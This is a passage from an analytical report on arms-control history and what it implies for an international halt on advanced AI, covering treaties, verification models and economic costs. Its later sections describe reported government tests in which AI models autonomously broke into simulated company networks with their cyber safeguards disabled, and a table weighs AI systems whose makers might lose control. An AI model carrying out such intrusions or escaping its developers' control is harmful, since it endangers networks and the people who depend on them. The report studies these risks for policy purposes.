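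| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Moderate, with substitutes | Higher, as accuracy improved and China armed | Abolition of one class | Russia cheated; the treaty ended in 2019 |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Low | Ban on use and transfer | No known use on a large scale |
| Mines and cluster munitions, 1997 and 2008 | Low for most members | Higher for states near Russia | Abolition | Five members left one or both treaties |

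The two columns on value disagree in eight of the thirteen rows. In five of these, governments misjudged the weapon or had no firm estimate. They underrated bombing, gas shells and submarine attacks on trade, and all three agreements failed. Britain overrated its expanding bullet, and most admirals overrated the battleship. In the other three rows, the estimate was reasonable at the time, but missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and landmines later became more useful to some of the parties.

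This leaves a lot of room for hindsight. At signing, most parties thought six of the weapons weak or could not yet judge them: expanding bullets, bombing from balloons, gas shells, biological weapons, blinding lasers, and mines and cluster munitions. Restraint has held for only two of the six, the bullets and the lasers, if one strictly counts the loss of five members as a failure. A historian who goes by the later column will count bombing, gas shells and mines as valuable, which leaves three weak weapons, two of them successes. The success rate for weak weapons then doubles from a third to two thirds, only because the historian has reclassified three failures.

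Some well-known verdicts are weaker evidence because they were made in hindsight. In 1976 the American strategist Bernard Brodie cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a prime example of not wasting taxes on expensive and deficient weapons, according to the Stimson Center. By then the United States had closed its only missile-defence site. McNamara's 1966 estimates are better evidence because he made them before he knew the outcome.

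The record supports a narrower version of the claim. The military value that governments see in a weapon at the time of signing is a fair guide to what they will sign, and later changes in that value help to explain when they leave. In several cases, evidence that a weapon had become more useful appeared before the breakdown. North Korea fired its rocket over Japan three years before the United States gave notice that it would leave the missile-defence treaty, and Finland's officers had watched the war in Ukraine for three years before their government gave up the mine ban. In the table, the only proposal that produced no agreement concerned the atomic bomb, which one side alone had and valued above any other weapon. However, this comparison depends on which cases were chosen.

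### Weapons that nobody tried to ban

Historians write about treaties and famous failures but seldom about weapons that no government ever proposed to limit. This can produce selection bias, a false pattern that appears because the cases were not a fair sample.

Suppose there are 100 weapons, 50 of high military value and 50 of low value. Governments try to ban five of the high-value weapons and 25 of the low-value ones.

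| | High-value weapons | Low-value weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weapons | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts at a ban | 5 | 25 |
| Successful bans | 2 | 10 |
| Success per attempt | 40% | 40% |
| Success per weapon | 4% | 20% |

In this example, attempts to ban low-value and high-value weapons had the same 40 percent chance of success. A historian who studied only the 12 successful bans might conclude that bans on valuable weapons usually fail, since ten of the 12 concerned low-value weapons. Military value still matters a great deal, because governments are five times as likely to try to ban a low-value weapon, which makes it five times as likely to end up under a ban. Someone who studies only the talks will miss this effect, because it occurs before they begin.

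The 40 percent rate for valuable weapons would also be a poor forecast for the other 45. Diplomats would probably have started with the five that looked most promising, perhaps because both sides were short of money or the weapons cancelled each other out.

The real record has the same gap. Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control since antiquity and mark only six as outright failures, although they regard restraint as the exception. Most of the entries are concluded agreements. The list omits the Baruch Plan and the proposal of the early 1930s to abolish bombers. The nine cases here lean the same way, since eight of them produced at least one signed agreement. Lippert (2025) points out in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* that states have yet to limit cyberweapons or drones, which have proved pivotal in Ukraine. He also notes that when NATO and the Warsaw Pact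 negotiated limits on conventional forces in Europe, NATO insisted on leaving out navies, in which it was stronger.

A related problem affects the agreements that states do keep. In the 1990s, scholars of international law observed that states comply with most of their treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted this observation but rejected the optimistic conclusion, arguing that states comply largely because most treaties ask them to do little that they would not have done anyway. They called how much change a treaty demands its depth, and thought that deeper treaties would need stronger enforcement.

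By this standard, several successes in the table are shallow. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a ceiling that President Bush had already announced, and the ban on blinding lasers followed Pentagon policy. Perfect compliance with such agreements is weak evidence of how states treat weapons they prize. The Washington treaty and the INF Treaty were deeper because they required navies and armies to destroy new or half-built weapons. Both treaties eventually broke down. Two cases prove little, but these fit what Downs and his colleagues would have expected.

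Most counts also leave out restraint without a written agreement, which may bias them in the other direction. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-edged bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners who carried it. Scharre and Lamberth also say that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly agreed not to field anti-satellite weapons or neutron bombs, which are nuclear weapons that kill mainly by radiation. If states often hold back on useful weapons and write nothing down, the treaties understate how much restraint is possible. It is hard to know how common this is, because a state that holds back may simply not want the weapon.

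### What inspectors would see

Coe and Vaynman explain the rarity of agreements differently. They think states could usually agree to give up even very powerful weapons if they could let inspectors in without exposing other secrets.

In their model, one state may arm and another watches it. In each period the watcher can offer terms to settle their dispute, use force, or arm itself. The other state can spend *k* on a weapons programme, which succeeds in that period with probability *λ*. Success is obvious to everyone and lets the state demand better terms. If the programme has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability *τ*.

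Under an agreement, the watcher gives the other state better terms for as long as it sees no cheating. It can afford to do so because the two states together save *S* by avoiding an arms race or a war. An agreement without inspections can work if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλg*

Here *δ* is the weight states give to the next period compared with the present one, and *g* is what a state gains by getting the weapon rather than facing punishment. The right side is the expected profit from one period of cheating, which is the chance of success times the gain, less the cost. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose. It multiplies the surplus *S* by the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because the programme succeeds or because the watcher detects it first.

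The next table uses invented numbers, with *δ* at 0.9, *λ* at 0.2 and *k* at 0.1. If *g* is 4 and *S* is 2, the right side is 0.62 and the left side is 0.36 + 1.44*τ*, so *τ* must be at least 0.18.

| Gain from arming (*g*) | Detection chance needed if *S* = 2 | Detection chance needed if *S* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.43 | No chance is high enough |

Military value affects *g*, the gain from arming. States can give up a weak weapon without monitoring each other, but they need good intelligence to give up a valuable one. Holding *S*, the saving from an agreement, fixed is a simplification, since Coe and Vaynman's proofs imply that a larger gain from arming can move the two states from an uneasy peace into conflict, which changes that saving.

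In the last cell, even certain detection is not enough, because the cheater has a one-in-five chance of getting the weapon before the watcher can react. Coe and Vaynman assume that the watcher reacts quickly, so little can happen in one period. If the periods are half as long, which halves *λ* and *k*, a detection chance of 0.49 is enough. On their assumption, some level of monitoring would always make an agreement possible, however tempting the weapon.

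Inspectors may supply that monitoring, but a visit to a base can also show how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. The inspecting state must learn enough to deter cheating, but not so much that it would do better to use what it learned in an attack. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. For example, letting inspectors check a ban on producing nuclear material would be fairly safe, because the plants are few, large and slow. But to check a ban on turning the material into bombs, they would have to visit many military bases, where a state could pass off the work as tests of ordinary explosives.

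Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods of military rivalry, which by their count make up almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. One is the dispute between Iraq and the United States after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security, which was also responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. Saddam had reason to worry about the inspectors, because the CIA had penetrated their teams and was helping his opponents plot against him. American officials read his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

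Between the world wars, the great powers capped battleships, which spies could count, but failed to cap armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly to hide its weakness. The First Lord of the Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials worried about what Japan might learn about their defences in the Philippines.

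Coe and Vaynman compare two rounds of Cold War talks on intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. In the later round, American officials proposed continuous access to a single plant and a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a legal one. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting the country.

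The Iraqi case is hard to explain by military value alone, since Iraq was not keeping any weapons, although it planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. The other two tests are less clear. Battleships were easy to count, but each side's battleships also offset the other's, so either fact could explain the treaty. France wanted to keep Germany's army inferior, which would have caused trouble even with perfect inspections. The INF missiles had good substitutes, so their low military value could explain why they were given up. Outside these tests, the American objection to the mine ban was about defending Korea and had little to do with inspection.

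The Biological Weapons Convention fits the model badly. It had no inspectors, and spies could not find a hidden laboratory, so it did not meet the model's condition for an agreement. The Soviet Union did cheat, as the model would predict, but the United States had signed anyway because it stood to lose little. In most of the other cases the two explanations are connected, because the greater a weapon's military value, the more closely states must watch each other, and the more likely they are to see something they could exploit.

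### Political change and hostility

The military value of weapons and the options for inspecting them often stay the same for years before an agreement suddenly becomes possible. In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman attributes many such openings to political upheaval inside one of the states. She has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

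She argues that upheaval makes a rival less predictable, and that this uncertainty can help states reach an agreement. A state that is sure its rival will cheat never signs. If a new leader or public unrest makes it less sure, it may take the risk, provided it gets intrusive inspections. States that used to trust each other hedge by turning an informal understanding into a written agreement with light monitoring. Neither kind of state needs to believe that the change is for the better.

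The INF talks illustrate the first path. In December 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's political troubles after a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran and a defeat in the congressional elections. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met with him and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and so how much verification to demand. The missiles' military value had hardly changed, so political change explains the timing much better. It explains less about which weapons states will limit. Leaders change often, and a historian can find some upheaval shortly before most agreements.

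The strategist Colin S. Gray was far more pessimistic. He argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that the more two countries want to fight, the less they want to limit their weapons, which he called the arms control paradox. Bauer summarizes it as arms control being "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible", although she thinks arms control remains useful. Trachtenberg applies the paradox to the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025). He writes that the United States does not need a treaty with Britain or France, and cannot get a worthwhile one from Russia or China because both of those countries want to overturn the order it defends.

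Both Trachtenberg and Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, cite the Soviet build-up after 1972. American officials had hoped that a ban on missile defences would remove the reason for more offensive missiles, but the Soviet Union then added thousands of warheads. Dodge concludes that rivals arm to reach their own political goals and pay little attention to American restraint. However, the 1972 agreements did not limit warheads and the United States had started adding them first, which weakens this evidence.

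Gray's paradox explains why agreements tend to follow a thaw in relations. It is harder to reconcile with May 1972, when the superpowers signed two major agreements while American forces were fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam. It would be circular to defend the paradox by inferring from the agreements themselves that relations were good enough, just as it is circular to infer that a weapon had little military value because states gave it up.

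Hostility also affects military value directly. For example, Finland's growing fear of Russia made its old types of mine useful again. Gray's explanation and the military-value claim predict the same outcome in such cases, so these cases cannot show which is right.

### When the stronger side gives ground

If states protect their military advantages, the stronger side in a negotiation should rarely sign away its lead. Lippert and Jordan Becker checked this in a chapter covering 29 agreements on conventional forces in Europe between 1919 and 2015. These include the naval treaties, the INF Treaty (which also covered conventional missiles), and ceasefires such as the one in Georgia in 2008.

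The military balance stayed the same in 22 of the agreements. The stronger side gave up part of its lead in seven, and it never ended up weaker than its rival. Shortage of money seems to have mattered most. By Lippert's coding, the stronger side was under financial strain in nine cases and gave up part of its lead in five of them. It did so in only two of the 20 cases without such strain. Britain accepted parity with the United States in 1922 partly because it could not afford an arms race.

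This supports the idea that states guard an advantage, but not quite the idea that they guard valuable weapons. Two navies that each scrap half their battleships give up a great deal without changing the balance between them. Lippert's sample also leaves out tacit restraint and failed proposals, so he cannot tell how often a stronger side refused to give ground. Several of his agreements are peace terms for defeated countries, in which the winner had no reason to concede anything.

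A companion study, Lippert's *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (2024), compared 22 agreements and found that limits on national forces were more likely to fail when the parties were great-power rivals. Agreements between such rivals also tended to fail if they gave no role to an international organisation. The first result is consistent with Gray's view, but the second suggests that the design of an agreement matters even between rivals.

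### Treaties on weapons of little use

Some of the most durable treaties ban things that hardly anyone wanted to do. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty keeps weapons off the continent. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids weapons on the moon and weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and the 1971 Seabed Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. A 1976 convention forbids them to use the weather or the environment as a weapon. Scharre and Lamberth count all of these as successes, and conclude that bans on taking weapons into new places have worked only where the rule was clear and the military value low.

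This perfect record is weaker evidence for the importance of military value than it seems, because the treaties may have changed very little. In the earlier two-state example, neither state builds a weak weapon, with or without a treaty. A missile fixed to the seabed was such a weapon, since a submarine could do the same job better. Weather modification is a partial exception. American aircraft had seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to wash out enemy supply routes, though nobody established that this did much good.

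The seabed and Antarctic treaties may have had some value as insurance. A state unsure what military uses the seabed might have in thirty years could stop worrying that its rival would find them first. The balloon ban of 1899 offered the same reassurance but lapsed when aircraft improved. Nothing has yet made the seabed or Antarctica attractive places for weapons, so the treaties covering them have not been tested in the same way.

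### States that gave up nuclear weapons

Nuclear renunciation is a harder test for the claim, because no weapon has more military value. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, five states may keep nuclear weapons and all other members promise not to acquire them. In return, members get access to civilian nuclear power, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, whereas many people at the time of the treaty expected 25 to 30 within a few decades. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea is the only member that has left.

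Scharre and Lamberth (2022) credit the treaty with reversing or containing the nuclear ambitions of Libya, Syria, South Korea, Iran and South Africa. Not all of this restraint was voluntary. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. South Korea dropped its programme in the 1970s under American pressure and kept the protection of American forces, so it had a substitute for its own bomb.

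South Africa comes closest to refuting the strong version of the claim. It built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Its government said it did so because the threat had passed. Cuba had agreed in December 1988 to withdraw its troops from neighbouring Angola, about a year before President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs destroyed, so there was evidence that the bombs had lost value before he made the decision. Critics suspect that he also did not want to leave them to a future black government.

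Ukraine gave up more nuclear warheads than Britain, France and China had between them. It inherited them when the Soviet Union broke up and had sent the last to Russia by 1996, in exchange for money, reactor fuel and assurances about its borders. But Russia had kept control of the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to be able to use the weapons itself, so they were worth much less to Ukraine than to Russia.

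The military value that matters thus depends on a state's own enemies, allies and budget. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons either face no threat grave enough to need them or have an ally that deters such threats. The governments of India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea each saw a grave threat and did not trust an ally to deter it. All four built nuclear weapons and have kept them.

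## Civilian economic value as a second obstacle

Armed forces may be ready to give up a weapon while the country still needs the technology behind it for civilian purposes. A ban on all uses of such dual-use technology gives up its civilian benefits, but a ban on only the military uses lets a state that cheats hide a weapons programme inside a civilian industry.

In the earlier two-state example, even a small civilian benefit can block a complete ban. Suppose the technology also brings each state a civilian benefit *b*, which the ban would end. If both states hold the technology, each gets *a* − *h* − *c* + *b*, so they want the ban only if *b* is smaller than *c* + *h* − *a*. For the cancelling weapon, with *a* and *h* at 4 and *c* at 1, the limit is 1, because the ban saves each state only the cost of the weapon.

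A ban on only military uses preserves *b* but makes cheating cheaper. A state that already owns airliners pays little extra to turn them into bombers, so *c* falls. If *c* falls from 1 to 0.2 while *h* stays at 4, the highest risk of being cheated that a state can accept, *c*/*h*, drops from one in four to one in twenty. Civilian factories also make military production easier to hide, which makes cheating more likely.

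### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

Almost all weapons technology is dual use to some degree, yet states have limited warships and rockets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two features of a technology to explain why states limit some dual-use technologies and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how its makers develop it, where armed forces deploy it and how quickly an owner can convert it. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy.

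States need more information to detect cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is widespread, inspectors looking for one weapon will also see other weapons and trade secrets, so the transparency–security trade-off applies to commercial as well as military secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. Some changed character over time, so the test covers 29 episodes.

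| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Prediction | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Few obstacles | 2 | Agreements on long-range rockets after 1970 and on early space technology |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Agreements possible with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
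| Easy to tell apart | High | Agreements possible with restricted inspections or none | 16 | Many agreements, including those on warships, aircraft and artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | High | Agreements fail | 5 | None on cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles or later space technology; the Biological Weapons Convention is the exception |

When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States demanded inspections of both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known launch centres, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credited better satellites for the 1972 agreements, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles and space rockets had also become easier to tell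 apart.

By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armies and businesses were coming to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. Because the rivals and the year were the same, this comparison is better evidence for the theory than the totals in the table. Vaynman and Volpe classified each episode knowing how it had ended. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because it lacks verification, although states did sign it.

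### Bombers and airliners, 1932–34

In the early 1930s many people in Britain expected the next war to begin with a "knock-out blow", an air attack on cities so severe that the government would surrender within weeks. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) shows that they feared airliners as well as bombers. In 1922 the air power writer P. R. C. Groves had urged Britain to subsidise its airlines so that they could supply a bomber fleet in wartime. If governments scrapped their air forces, the country with the most airliners might be the strongest in the air.

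The League of Nations disarmament conference faced this problem soon after it opened in 1932. In April the French delegation argued that arming a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. The *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (League of Nations, 1932) proposed that only international bodies be allowed to own large transport aircraft, which the League could requisition for use against an aggressor. France wanted to limit the size of aircraft that stayed in national hands, but thought international ownership would let air transport keep developing.

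In July 1932 the conference agreed in principle to end all bombing from the air, subject to limits on military aircraft and rules for civil ones. Three months later the Spanish delegate, de Madariaga (1932), noted in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* that the experts had not agreed which air weapons were offensive. In February 1933 the British delegate, Anthony Eden, said that air forces could not be abolished without international control of civil aviation. His American counterpart replied that geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable for the United States, according to the Press Association's *Regulation of Aviation*.

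Britain then proposed a treaty, the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933), under which the abolition of military aircraft "must be dependent on the effective supervision of civil aviation". If nobody could devise such supervision, states would agree on caps instead. In the meantime, the largest air powers could keep 500 aeroplanes each, and League inspectors would check that manufacturers were not designing civil aircraft for war. A cap was easier to accept because a few dozen converted airliners would matter far less against 500 military aircraft than against none.

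The conference's air commission met the day after the date on Britain's draft, but three years later it had not met again, according to Hansard (1936), the record of the British Parliament. In July 1934 the government told Parliament that other states had not reached a general agreement on internationalising civil aviation (Hansard, 1934).

Some campaigners thought the danger from converted airliners was manageable. Philip Noel Baker proposed an international force of about 1,000 fighters, which he expected to outperform any converted airliner. He estimated that the force would cost no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe spent on national air forces.

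The delegates repeatedly made abolition conditional on controlling civil aviation, so the economic value of civil aviation was a real barrier rather than a later excuse. There were other obstacles: governments valued bombers highly, Britain wanted to go on bombing for "police purposes" in outlying regions, and Germany left the conference in October 1933.

The case also shows a problem with how the theory classifies aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe rate military aircraft as easy to distinguish from civil ones from 1903 onward, and they leave this conference out of their aircraft case. Civil and military designs did diverge during the 1930s, as airlines sought comfort and efficiency and air forces sought speed. But the delegates had to judge what harm an airliner could do to a disarmed country. If Vaynman and Volpe had classified aircraft as the delegates saw them, the conference's failure would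 have supported their theory.

### Chemical plants under inspection

Chemical factories can also serve both civilian and military purposes. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and dyes, can be turned into mustard gas in one step. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. It also sorts the most worrying ones into three lists, with the tightest limits on chemicals that have almost no civilian use and the lightest on those that industry makes in bulk.

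The chemical industry's output is worth $3–4 trillion a year, so governments had a great deal to protect. After the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections in 1987, negotiators turned to the thousands of civilian plants that could make weapons. They settled on managed access, which allows inspectors to enter any site but lets the owner lock away data and cover sensitive equipment. Many chemical companies already worked under government inspection at home, and they helped write procedures to protect their trade secrets.

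In a typical year before the COVID-19 pandemic, the inspectors made 241 industry inspections, while almost 5,000 sites were liable to receive one. States can accept this gap because a hidden stock of poison gas would not give a state that cheated a decisive advantage over a well-equipped enemy. A similar gap in the inspection of nuclear bombs or bomb material would be much harder to accept.

### Nuclear power and the enrichment problem

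In 1946 Lilienthal's consultants thought it hopeless to inspect nuclear plants under national control, but states later tried it under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members without nuclear weapons may produce nuclear material as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check where it goes. Its inspectors measure the material, compare it with the operator's accounts, and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits.

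Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted close nuclear inspections because nuclear technology is isolated from most other industries and military forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors as industrial spies, but their concern was limited to the nuclear industry. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

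Enrichment is the treaty's weak point. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, power stations typically use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and bombs usually need about 90 percent. Most of the work comes early, because a plant must process a lot of natural uranium to get a little enriched material. By the time uranium reaches 4 percent, the plant has done about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90, and by 20 percent about nine-tenths. A country with a legal fuel plant can therefore come close to a bomb without breaking the treaty, which sets no ceiling on enrichment.

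When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment. The IAEA had been reporting the stock's growth, but its inspectors could warn other governments without being able to make Iran stop. The 2015 nuclear agreement had addressed this problem by limiting the civilian activity itself, capping enrichment at 3.67 percent and keeping the stockpile small, until the United States withdrew in 2018.

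### The Montreal Protocol

States have also phased out a profitable civilian product. Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to phase them out by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

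The cost of complying with the Montreal Protocol was modest. CFCs made up only about 2 percent of the sales of DuPont, the largest producer, and DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency put the American cost of the protocol at $21 billion and the long-run benefits at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. By these estimates, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the benefits to the United States would have far exceeded its costs even if it had acted alone, so it was not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

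Other governments had less to gain, so the protocol added incentives. Members stopped trading CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and rich members paid for poorer ones to switch. Cheating also leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and later measurements traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

The protocol shows that states can close down a civilian product line worldwide, but halting AI would be much harder. A country that secretly made CFCs gained some cheap refrigerant, while one that secretly built better AI might gain a military lead. A less capable model is also a poor substitute for a more capable one. Countries that joined a halt could copy the protocol's trade rules by refusing to sell advanced chips to outsiders, but this would not stop a country that can make its own.

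### Measuring AI on the two dimensions

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be among the technologies for which agreements fail. Any sign of a system's purpose would lie deep in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. States would refuse, because their other weapons and their companies' products would use the same methods.

Figures from late 2026 support the forecast of high integration. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centres, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Use is broad but still uneven. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman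 crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup found that 53 percent of American employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily.

Distinguishability depends on what the agreement forbids. An AI halt, meaning an agreement between states to stop developing systems above some level of capability or computing power, would cover both civilian and military systems. Inspectors would have to tell whether a data centre was training a forbidden system or running a permitted one, often on the same chips. They would not have to work out what a new system was for, just as the American inspectors at Votkinsk did not have to count banned missiles.

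In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They leave both out of their count because neither is a weapon and states had little to gain from limiting them together. The lack of past treaties on computers is therefore weak evidence about whether governments would agree to a halt they saw as protecting them from a shared danger.

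A halt avoids much of the problem of telling military from civilian AI, but it also means losing civilian benefits. The size of the loss depends on whether the halt covers all AI or only new systems above a threshold.

### What an AI halt would cost

Economists have mostly estimated what AI adds to the economy, which is only a rough guide to what a halt would cost. The closest measure of what users would lose if all AI stopped comes from Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who asked Americans how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. They reported in a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article that the average answer was $98, which implied a benefit of $97 billion in 2024. That figure leaves out other countries and most of the value to businesses, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

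Forecasts of the wider gains differ greatly. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7 percent over ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Both forecasts mainly concern businesses adopting kinds of AI that already existed or were foreseeable. Businesses could still obtain most of those gains if a halt applied only to new systems above a threshold set at today's level.

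A threshold halt would give up the benefits of systems that do not exist yet, and those benefits are even harder to estimate. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) found it plausible that AI able to replace human workers in most jobs would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, but they thought nobody should be very confident of this.

The next table uses invented numbers to compare the two kinds of halt. Existing systems bring a benefit of 100 in the first year, and this grows by 20 a year as more people adopt them. New systems would add 30 in the second year. Their contribution then grows by 30 a year if progress is slow, or triples each year if progress is fast.

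| Type of halt | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 3 | Cost in year 5 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI, slow progress | 100 | 200 | 300 | 1,000 |
| New systems only, slow progress | 0 | 60 | 120 | 300 |
| All AI, fast progress | 100 | 230 | 990 | 1,900 |
| New systems only, fast progress | 0 | 90 | 810 | 1,200 |

The public loses nothing in the first year of a halt on new systems, because people keep the tools they have. In this respect the halt resembles a cap that leaves existing weapons in service, and Watts found that states give up weapons more easily before fielding them. But the loss grows each year, and if AI would otherwise have advanced quickly, most of it comes at the end of the halt. Governments that expect the most from future AI would therefore have the strongest economic reason to refuse a long halt or to leave one early.

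Investors would feel the loss much sooner than the public. Technology companies are paying for data centres now in the hope of selling better systems later, so their share prices could fall as soon as governments announced a halt. The data centres would keep some of their value, since companies could use them to run permitted models. But the leading developers could no longer stay ahead by building more capable systems, and competitors that reached the threshold too would probably drive down prices.

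## What the record predicts for halting prized AI capabilities

Any government would hesitate to halt AI because of the lost profits and services. Its armed forces might also resist, depending on which capability the halt took away. Scharre and Lamberth compare a pledge of "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. No great power would have kept such a pledge, yet many gave up a few industrial products, such as small explosive bullets. Scharre and Lamberth therefore think a ban on all military uses of AI is infeasible but narrower limits may be possible.

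The table shows how four capabilities compare on the questions that mattered most in the earlier cases. The answers are rough judgements, and they differ enough between capabilities that a single forecast for "AI" would be misleading.

| Question | Offensive cyber operations | Help with biological weapons | Automated AI research | General systems their makers might not control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
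| Gain to the holder | High, for spying and sabotage | Low for nuclear powers, higher for weak states and terrorists | Possibly very high, through faster progress in everything else | Very high if control holds, negative if it fails |
| Who gains most | States with the best models | Those without other powerful weapons | The leader | The leader, if it keeps control |
| Do the gains cancel? | Partly, since defenders can use the same tools | Partly, through a slow threat of retaliation | Largely, between equals | Largely, between equals |
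| Substitutes | Human hackers, who are scarce | Nuclear weapons, for states that have them | Human researchers, who are slower | Less capable AI |
| Can others see cheating? | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly, apart from the data centres | Partly, if the system needs very large data centres |

### Offensive cyber operations

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network's designers had not planted a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network had done so only that April.

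GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). However, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. An alert team might have stopped the model. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The test is therefore a poor guide to what criminals could do with the public version. It is a better guide to military value, because a state that controls its own model can leave the safeguards off.

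Britain's cyber security agency responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before an attacker does, so some of the advantage cancels out, but the gains from spying do not. Two states that read each other's secrets may each prefer this to neither being able to, especially if both also spy on third countries. In the earlier two-state example, a weapon whose gains don't cancel out is worth having even if both sides hold it, and neither side proposes a ban.

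States have never agreed to limit cyber weapons, and a ban on developing AI for hacking would be even harder to verify, because companies need the same capability to test their own defences. A promise not to attack certain targets, such as the systems that control nuclear weapons, would require states to give up less. Fear of retaliation has enforced most promises of this kind in wartime, but it works poorly when the victim cannot tell who attacked.

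### Help with biological weapons

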